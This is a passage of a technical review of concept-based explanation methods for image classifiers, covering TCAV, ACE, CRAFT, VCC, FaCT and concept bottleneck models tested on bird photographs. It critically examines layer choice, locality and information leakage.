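With TCAV, a person has to choose the concepts. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds candidates automatically. It divides photographs into small regions of similar pixels, then groups the regions that produce similar responses in a chosen layer. The regions depend only on the pixels, so changing the layer can change how they are grouped but not the regions themselves. If the segmentation splits every wheel into rim and tyre, no layer will yield a concept for the whole wheel.

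CRAFT, from 2023, starts with crops of photographs. It collects a layer's responses to many crops as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for two matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Chorna and colleagues note that CRAFT applies its extraction recursively, so it can split a broad concept into narrower ones. The layer determines which directions the factorisation can find, and the crop size limits how much of an object a concept can include.

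Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use the network's responses to find the segments as well. They start at the highest chosen layer and group positions with similar responses into segments. Then they move to the next lower layer and divide each segment again. In every layer, they sort the segments into concepts by their average responses.

One method links a concept to one in a higher layer by training a concept activation vector (CAV) for the lower concept and testing whether a small step along it makes the higher layer's responses match the higher concept more closely. As in TCAV, the strength of the link is the share of segments for which it does. In a ResNet-18 trained on birds, the concepts for the indigo bunting included branches and the colour blue in the first two stages. The third stage had concepts for branches, background and the bird's head,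 which fed into concepts for the bird in the fourth.

The table gives the average size of a segment as a percentage of the image. MViT and ViT-B are vision transformers.

| Layer | ACE, ResNet-50 | VCC, ResNet-50 | VCC, VGG16 | VCC, MViT | VCC, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 23.9 | 15.5 | 28.1 | 35.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.1 |

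Kowal and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method's segments grow with the receptive field, whereas ACE's stay near 2%. The receptive fields they list for ResNet-50 are actually the ones the usual recurrence gives for ResNet-18, but ResNet-50's also grow at every stage.

The transformers are a problem for this argument, because their segments grow five- to sevenfold even though their theoretical receptive field covers the whole image in every layer. Part of the growth must come from the method. Every segment in a lower layer lies inside a segment from the layer above, so segments can only stay the same size or shrink on the way down, whatever the network does. If the method cut each segment in two at every layer, the average sizes from the fourth layer to the first would be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. ResNet-50's averages are 47.9%, 23.9%, 11.9% and 4.2%.

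The network's responses must have some effect on segment size, since VGG16's segments shrink to a third of their size between the fourth and third layers and ViT-B's only to two thirds. But we can't tell from the table how much of the growth across layers reflects the concepts in each layer. Segmenting every layer separately, or running the method on an untrained network, would help to measure that share.

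In ResNet-50, links from the fourth layer to the class averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 to 0.55 for links between the layers below. Kowal and colleagues attribute this to the stronger influence of late layers on the output. However, the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because they calculated the links to the class with ordinary TCAV after the final block, where each CAV can score only 0 or 1.

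### Tracing early and late concepts in one network

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for assuming that concepts are small, belong to one class or have a fixed size. They built networks in which concepts are part of the calculation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the responses of an intermediate layer as a combination of concepts, and the later layers receive only this reconstruction.

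The networks use a special kind of layer, called B-cos. If $\hat w$ is a unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, its response to an input $x$ is

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

where $B$ is a constant. For any given image, the second factor is a fixed number, so each layer acts as a matrix multiplication. The whole stack then reduces to a single matrix, without constants left over, and the class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. The same property makes it possible to trace each concept back to the pixels without enlarging a coarse map.

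In one example, an image of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the class score, and a late-layer concept for wheels contributes to the same score. The contributions within each layer add up to the whole score, so yellow and wheels are not competing explanations, and adding their shares would be a mistake. Some of the evidence from yellow pixels may reach the output through a late-layer concept for the side of a bus.

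Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured a concept's size by the number of pixels needed to account for 80% of its traced evidence, and found that size varied widely within layers. They found a small late-layer concept for bicycle helmets in a convolutional network and a large early-layer concept for wooden texture in a transformer. This contrasts with the steady growth of VCC's segments and supports the suspicion that the segmentation produces much of that growth.

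The contributions also predicted the effect of removing concepts. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, lowered the class score and accuracy faster than removing them in the order given by earlier methods' importance measures, especially in early layers. In one early block, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse, because those concepts contributed to every decision.

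In a study with 38 volunteers, highlighting the relevant pixels made early-layer concepts easier to interpret, by about half a point on a five-point scale. That figure seems to cover only concepts that had scored low without highlighting, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. The method lowers accuracy by up to 3 percentage points and requires a B-cos network, so it can't be used to explain an ordinary ResNet-50 after training.

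### Choosing a layer for stripes and for a wheel

Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary ResNet-50 uses stripes to recognise zebras and wheels to recognise cars. The stripes are 8 pixels wide, so a dark and a light one span 16 pixels, and the first stage's 35-pixel receptive fields can fit two such pairs. An 80-pixel wheel doesn't fit until the second stage, where the fields are 91 pixels wide. Since pixels near the edge of a field have little influence, the third stage is a more realistic starting point for the wheel. If the car is further away and its wheel is only 20 pixels wide, the first stage may be enough.

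These starting points apply to a unit or a probe at a single position. A CAV trained on a whole or pooled feature map combines many receptive fields, so a wheel CAV from the first stage may distinguish photographs with wheels from those without, yet not represent a wheel.

The next step is to train CAVs in several blocks from the starting point onwards and check their accuracy on new images. An early block should be enough to test whether the network distinguishes stripes. Testing whether stripes raise the zebra score should include late blocks as well, since the influence on "tiger" and "leopard" appeared only there. For the wheel, the test would run from the third stage to the second-to-last block. If the results differ between blocks, the conclusion is that the influence depends on the layer. Covering the wheel in the photographs, or removing its direction from the responses, can then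 test directly whether the network needs it.

Experiments support the advice to use several layers and several sets of random images, and algebra shows that the final block is unsuitable for TCAV. Nicolson and colleagues also recommend layers near the output, because probes tend to be more accurate and responses may contain less irrelevant information there. This is reasonable for complex concepts, but it doesn't show that late layers give more faithful TCAV scores. In the melanoma network, probes for dark image corners and borders were less accurate in later layers.

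Otherwise, researchers choose layers mostly out of habit. Nicolson and colleagues found that almost none of the published studies they reviewed had checked whether the layer affected the result, and one study of skin cancer used a single layer throughout. Kowal and colleagues use the ends of ResNet-50's four stages in their main comparisons and acknowledge that they have no method for selecting layers. When Chorna and colleagues compared TCAV with their own method, they ran TCAV on every layer and reported only its best result. This is generous to a competing method, but doing the same in an explanation would let researchers choose the layer that gives the answer they expect.

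## Do models that name concepts look at the part they name?

TCAV tests for concepts in a network that was not trained on them. A concept bottleneck model is trained to score concepts such as "curved beak" or "red wing" and then predict the species from those scores. In tests on bird photographs, the scores often depend little on the part they name. Smaller receptive fields reduce the species information in the scores, but a score computed from a small patch can still depend on the wrong part of the bird.

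### From concept scores to a species

In the form that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, and a label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a class:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The label predictor is often a weighted sum for each class. It can learn from the true concept labels or from the scores of a trained concept predictor. In joint training, the two predictors learn together, so mistakes about the species also change how the network scores concepts. In an intervention, a user replaces a wrong concept score and $f$ computes the class again.

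A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. From the image, it computes a vector $e_i^+$ for "present" and a vector $e_i^-$ for "absent", and passes on the mixture

$$e_i = \hat c_i\, e_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, e_i^-$$

These vectors improve accuracy, but two birds with the same displayed score for "curved beak" can have different vectors, and the label predictor can use that difference.

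Both kinds of model usually compute their concepts from the last layer of a network such as ResNet-18, where the receptive fields cover the whole bird. Training rewards a correct score for "curved beak" regardless of which features the model uses. If the training birds with curved beaks also tend to have brown wings, the model can use the wings to score "curved beak" correctly.

One annotator per photograph recorded 312 attributes for CUB-200-2011. Koh and colleagues produced the usual labels by taking a majority vote within each species and keeping 112 attributes, so all photographs of a species have the same labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore get every concept right, even the colour of a leg hidden behind a branch.

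### Changing pixels outside the region

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the local region $L_j(x)$ of concept $j$ as a smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A concept predictor respects locality if it uses only those pixels. Changing the others should then leave the score alone:

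$$x'_a = x_a \ \text{ for all } a \in L_j(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x')_j = g(x)_j$$

Their harshest test changes the pixels outside the region in whatever way shifts the score most. They ran it on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several places, where the shape in one place gives no information about the others. Networks with seven layers identified every shape correctly, yet changing the pixels outside the region shifted their scores by more than 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was at least 0.4 for every network in the main comparison.

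The shift grew with depth even among networks with equally large receptive fields after the last convolution, so Raman and colleagues attribute it to depth. This is evidence that field size alone doesn't explain the shift, but keeping the field constant doesn't show what happens when it shrinks. The test is also hard to pass with any field size. A model that reports the best match among many small patches would fail it, because painting a curved beak onto the sky could make the model report one.

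A milder test measures the largest difference in scores between real images that share the label for a concept. Training on more combinations of concepts reduced this difference. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a beak can be clearly visible in one image and blurred in another.

The researchers also derived a bound that explains why varied combinations help. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly. Among them are $s$ clues, each of which occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of images and, when it occurs, predicts a further concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. The error for that further concept is then at most

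$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten clues, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.3$, this comes to about 8%, without using any pixels from the concept's own region. The second term is the probability that none of the clues occurs, assuming they are independent. Clues about birds are rarely independent, so the actual error could be larger.

The third test blacks out a part of the image. A concept's score should change when the part it names is hidden, but not when an unrelated part is. The table gives the average change in score. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and the label-free CBM uses no human concept labels.

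| Model | CUB, own part | CUB, unrelated part | COCO, own object | COCO, unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the birds, which part the researchers covered made almost no difference. Covering the tail in one photograph, for example, didn't change the prediction for tail colour. Raman and colleagues recommend CEM and ProbCBM because, on the artificial images, pixels outside the named part changed their scores less. The bird results don't support that recommendation, because a tail score that hardly changes when the tail is covered is stable by not depending on the tail.

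### Does the evidence lie near the labelled part?

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CUB's keypoints to check where the evidence lies. For each concept, they computed a heat map with Grad-CAM++, put a box 90 pixels wide around its maximum and checked whether the labelled part was inside. If $I_c$ is the set of images that contain concept $c$, and there are $C$ concepts, the score is

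$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} \mathbb{1}\{\text{part of } c \text{ lies in the box}\}$$

For ordinary CBMs on eight different networks, $S$ ranged from 11.7% to 26.2%. The box covers 16% of the usual 224 by 224 pixel image, so some of these models did little better than a box placed at random. In one example, a model scored "grey forehead" at 86.4%, and still scored it at 82.7% after the researchers removed the bird's head from the picture.

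Some of the misses may come from the heat map, since Grad-CAM++ also assumes that a position in the last feature map describes the same place in the image. The example with the missing head doesn't depend on that assumption.

Huang and colleagues blame average pooling, which mixes evidence from all over the bird. Their model replaces it with part prototypes like ProtoPNet's and predicts each concept from the best matches. Extra training terms keep the deep feature map aligned with the image and push concepts about different parts towards different places. On a ResNet-34, $S$ rose from 21.1% to 70.5%, and species accuracy from 79.1% to 81.1%.

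The two values of $S$ aren't quite comparable, because the new model's heat maps come from its prototypes rather than Grad-CAM++, and one of the training terms directly controls where these maps are centred. More convincingly, blacking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy considerably more with the additional terms than without them. But the receptive fields are as large as before, so a prototype on the forehead can still use the rest of the bird.

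### How much do the concepts reveal about the species?

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, asked how accurate a concept model could be if it used only the concepts. They trained classifiers on the annotators' concept labels for each photograph, without the photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, where chance is 0.5%. Reported accuracies for CBMs and CEMs are often above 70%.

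The 37.5% isn't a strict limit. An annotator who answers "yes" to "curved beak" doesn't record how curved the beak is, but a network could legitimately use that information. Annotators also make mistakes. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

Part of the answer is that the labels describe whole species. They agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, or about 84% when the annotators were certain, because sometimes the part isn't visible or the males and females of a species look different. A concept predictor that always agreed with the annotators would therefore score about 82% against the species labels, but the CBM and CEM in the audit reached about 95%. A good predictor could exceed 82% without using cues to the species, because it wouldn't copy the annotators' mistakes, but Saralajew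 and colleagues argue that scores far above this level require such cues.

To test whether the models' predictions come from the displayed scores, they then trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone and, for the CEM, from its internal vectors. The table gives species accuracy.

| Model | Concept labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
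| CEM | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| CEM | per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| CBM | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| CBM | per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

With per-image labels, a probe trained on the CEM's displayed scores is 15 percentage points less accurate than the model itself. The missing information is in the CEM's vectors, so a user who reads the scores sees only part of what the prediction depends on. The CBM's gap is much smaller and may only reflect differences between training a probe and training the model. But the CBM's scores alone give far more than 37.5% accuracy, so they contain species information that the annotated concepts don't.

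### Concept scores from small patches

To find out how this information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models on one template. At each position $p$, the network computes a separate vector $z_i(p)$ for every concept and compares it with a learned vector $q_i$. The score is the best match anywhere in the image:

$$s_i(x) = \max_p \cos\big(z_i(p),\, q_i\big)$$

The models learned to predict only the concept labels, which in this case were assigned per species. The rows of the next table differ only in the underlying network, which is either a ResNet-50 or a BagNet whose units take input from patches 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide.

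| Network | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly, falls because a very small patch can't contain a whole beak or wing pattern. Species accuracy comes from a linear probe on the 112 finished scores, so it measures how much information they contain about the species. A fall in species accuracy can be an improvement if the lost information was unrelated to the named concepts.

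Given the fall from 72% to 43%, Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores comes from beyond a local patch, since 43% is close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 37.5% comes from per-image labels, while the models in the table learned from species labels. When BagNet-33 learned from per-image labels, its scores supported only 25%.

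The researchers also caution that swapping the network changes more than the receptive field. BagNets are less accurate on ImageNet, so their features may be worse in general. The probe combines 112 scores, and if each is slightly worse, the combined loss in species accuracy could be large. A fairer comparison would give the small-field network extra units until both networks had the same number of weights, as Farahat and colleagues did for sketches. The audit is good evidence that large fields let species information in, but it doesn't measure exactly how much.

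Accuracy also depends on design choices other than the receptive field. When BagNet-33 was also trained on the species, with its receptive field unchanged, species accuracy based on its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Using one vector for all concepts instead of one for each lowered both accuracies. With a shared vector, two concepts in the same patch, such as a wing's colour and its pattern, compete for a single direction.

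The length of the feature vector can carry species information as well. An ordinary CBM scores a concept with

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $h$ is the image's feature vector and $w_i$ the concept's weights. A longer $h$ strengthens many scores at once, whether or not its direction fits the concepts better. In a separate test on an ordinary CBM, fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, but hardly changed concept accuracy.

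### The head as a stand-in

Each BagNet-33 score comes from one patch 33 pixels wide, so the researchers could find the evidence without a heat map. They counted how often the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the labelled part. They included only concepts that were present and that the model recognised, and left out those that describe the whole bird, such as its size.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on labels per species | Trained on labels per image |
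|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the model often predicted the colour of the belly or wing from a patch on the head. The head is the most distinctive part of many birds, and a model that can identify the species from it can also predict all of that species' labels. A small receptive field can't prevent this, because it can still cover a patch of the head.

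Per-image labels weaken the shortcut because two birds with the same head can now have different labels for their bellies. The patches for body and wing concepts moved closer to the right place, but those for head concepts became less accurate. The patches for tail and leg concepts still failed. A random patch would pass for somewhat less than one keypoint in ten, so even 0.08 is no better than chance. In a stricter test, the researchers compared concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white belly and a white throat. The patch was closer to the correct part in 51.9% of cases with species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

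Keypoints can also be used to train a model directly on where to look. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a model with a separate summary of the image for each of 12 body parts. A fixed rule lets the concept "white throat" use only the throat summary. The rule alone doesn't make that summary describe the throat, so an extra training term pulls each summary towards its keypoint. Keypoints on fewer than 1% of the training images gave about three quarters of the improvement from labelling them all, and species accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised model's.

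However, this guarantee is incomplete because the summaries combine patches from a vision transformer, which has already exchanged information between all parts of the image. A wing concept can't use the beak summary, but the patches on the wing may contain information about the beak. Ramachandram's method limits which positions a concept uses but, unlike a BagNet, doesn't limit which pixels can affect each position.

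### Blurring the part

The position of a patch doesn't show how strongly a score depends on it, and a CEM has no such patches to examine. Saralajew and colleagues therefore blurred the part that each concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random places and unrelated parts. Both models had learned from species labels. The drops for unrelated parts and random places are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

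| | BagNet-33 model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after blurring the named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Drop after blurring an unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| Drop after blurring a random place | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Predicted species changes (named part blurred) | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The numbers in the two columns aren't comparable. The BagNet model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1. The CEM's scores are also probabilities, which change little near 0 and 1, so weaker evidence may lower a score of 0.99 only to 0.98, while the same weakening would lower a score of 0.5 noticeably. The models also have different underlying networks, and only the BagNet model received photographs cropped to the bird. The researchers tested them on different sets of images and concepts, about 69,000 pairs for one and 26,000 for the other.

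In the CEM, blurring the named part lowered the score barely more than blurring an unrelated one. The blur still changed the predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, but a user would have seen almost no sign of this in the displayed scores.

Blurring the named part changed the BagNet model's scores far more than blurring a random place. But blurring an unrelated part had about two thirds as much effect, which fits the model's use of the head as a stand-in. Blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring the parts named by other concepts lowered those concepts' scores by only 0.135.

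### Is leaked information always bad?

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's representation contains information that doesn't belong to the concept. For information about the class $Y$, this means

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

so the model's representation $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the class than the true label $C_i$ does. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, also measure leakage between concepts and offer guidelines for reducing both kinds. They describe the leakage of class information in CEMs as part of the design.

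Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and if it lacks "scales", a model that uses only the list may be unable to recognise reptiles. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. It has to supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

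Here $R$ is the additional information in the representation and $X$ is the image. Both sides measure what is left to learn about the class once the concepts $C$ are known. Information about each concept also has to stay in the component that an intervention changes, so that corrections still work.

His main example uses only 22 of CUB's concepts. A CBM with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values alongside the 22 scores identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. To make the larger model respond to corrections, he added a training term that penalises wrong species predictions when the model receives the true values of all the concepts. With this term, on average 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the model with minimal leakage, compared with 2.0 without it.

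This is a strong case against removing all leakage. If the additional values sit next to the concept scores, a user can see that the concepts explain only part of the prediction. But the argument doesn't cover a "curved beak" score that depends on the head's colour. Espinosa Zarlenga requires information about a concept to stay in one place in the representation, but he doesn't require it to come from one place in the photograph. A model that never uses the beak could still do well on his measures of concept accuracy, weights and corrections.

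Another weakness of the correction tests on this dataset is that they also use per-species labels, so each "true" value given to the model is a fact about the species, even if the part isn't visible in the photograph. Accuracy can therefore rise with every correction even if the scores have little to do with what a person would see there. A user who looks at the actual beak and corrects the score instead supplies a fact about that individual bird. Saralajew and colleagues expect such corrections to have misleading effects when the score really tracks the species, but they didn't test any. They accept that some leakage can be harmless, and ask researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.
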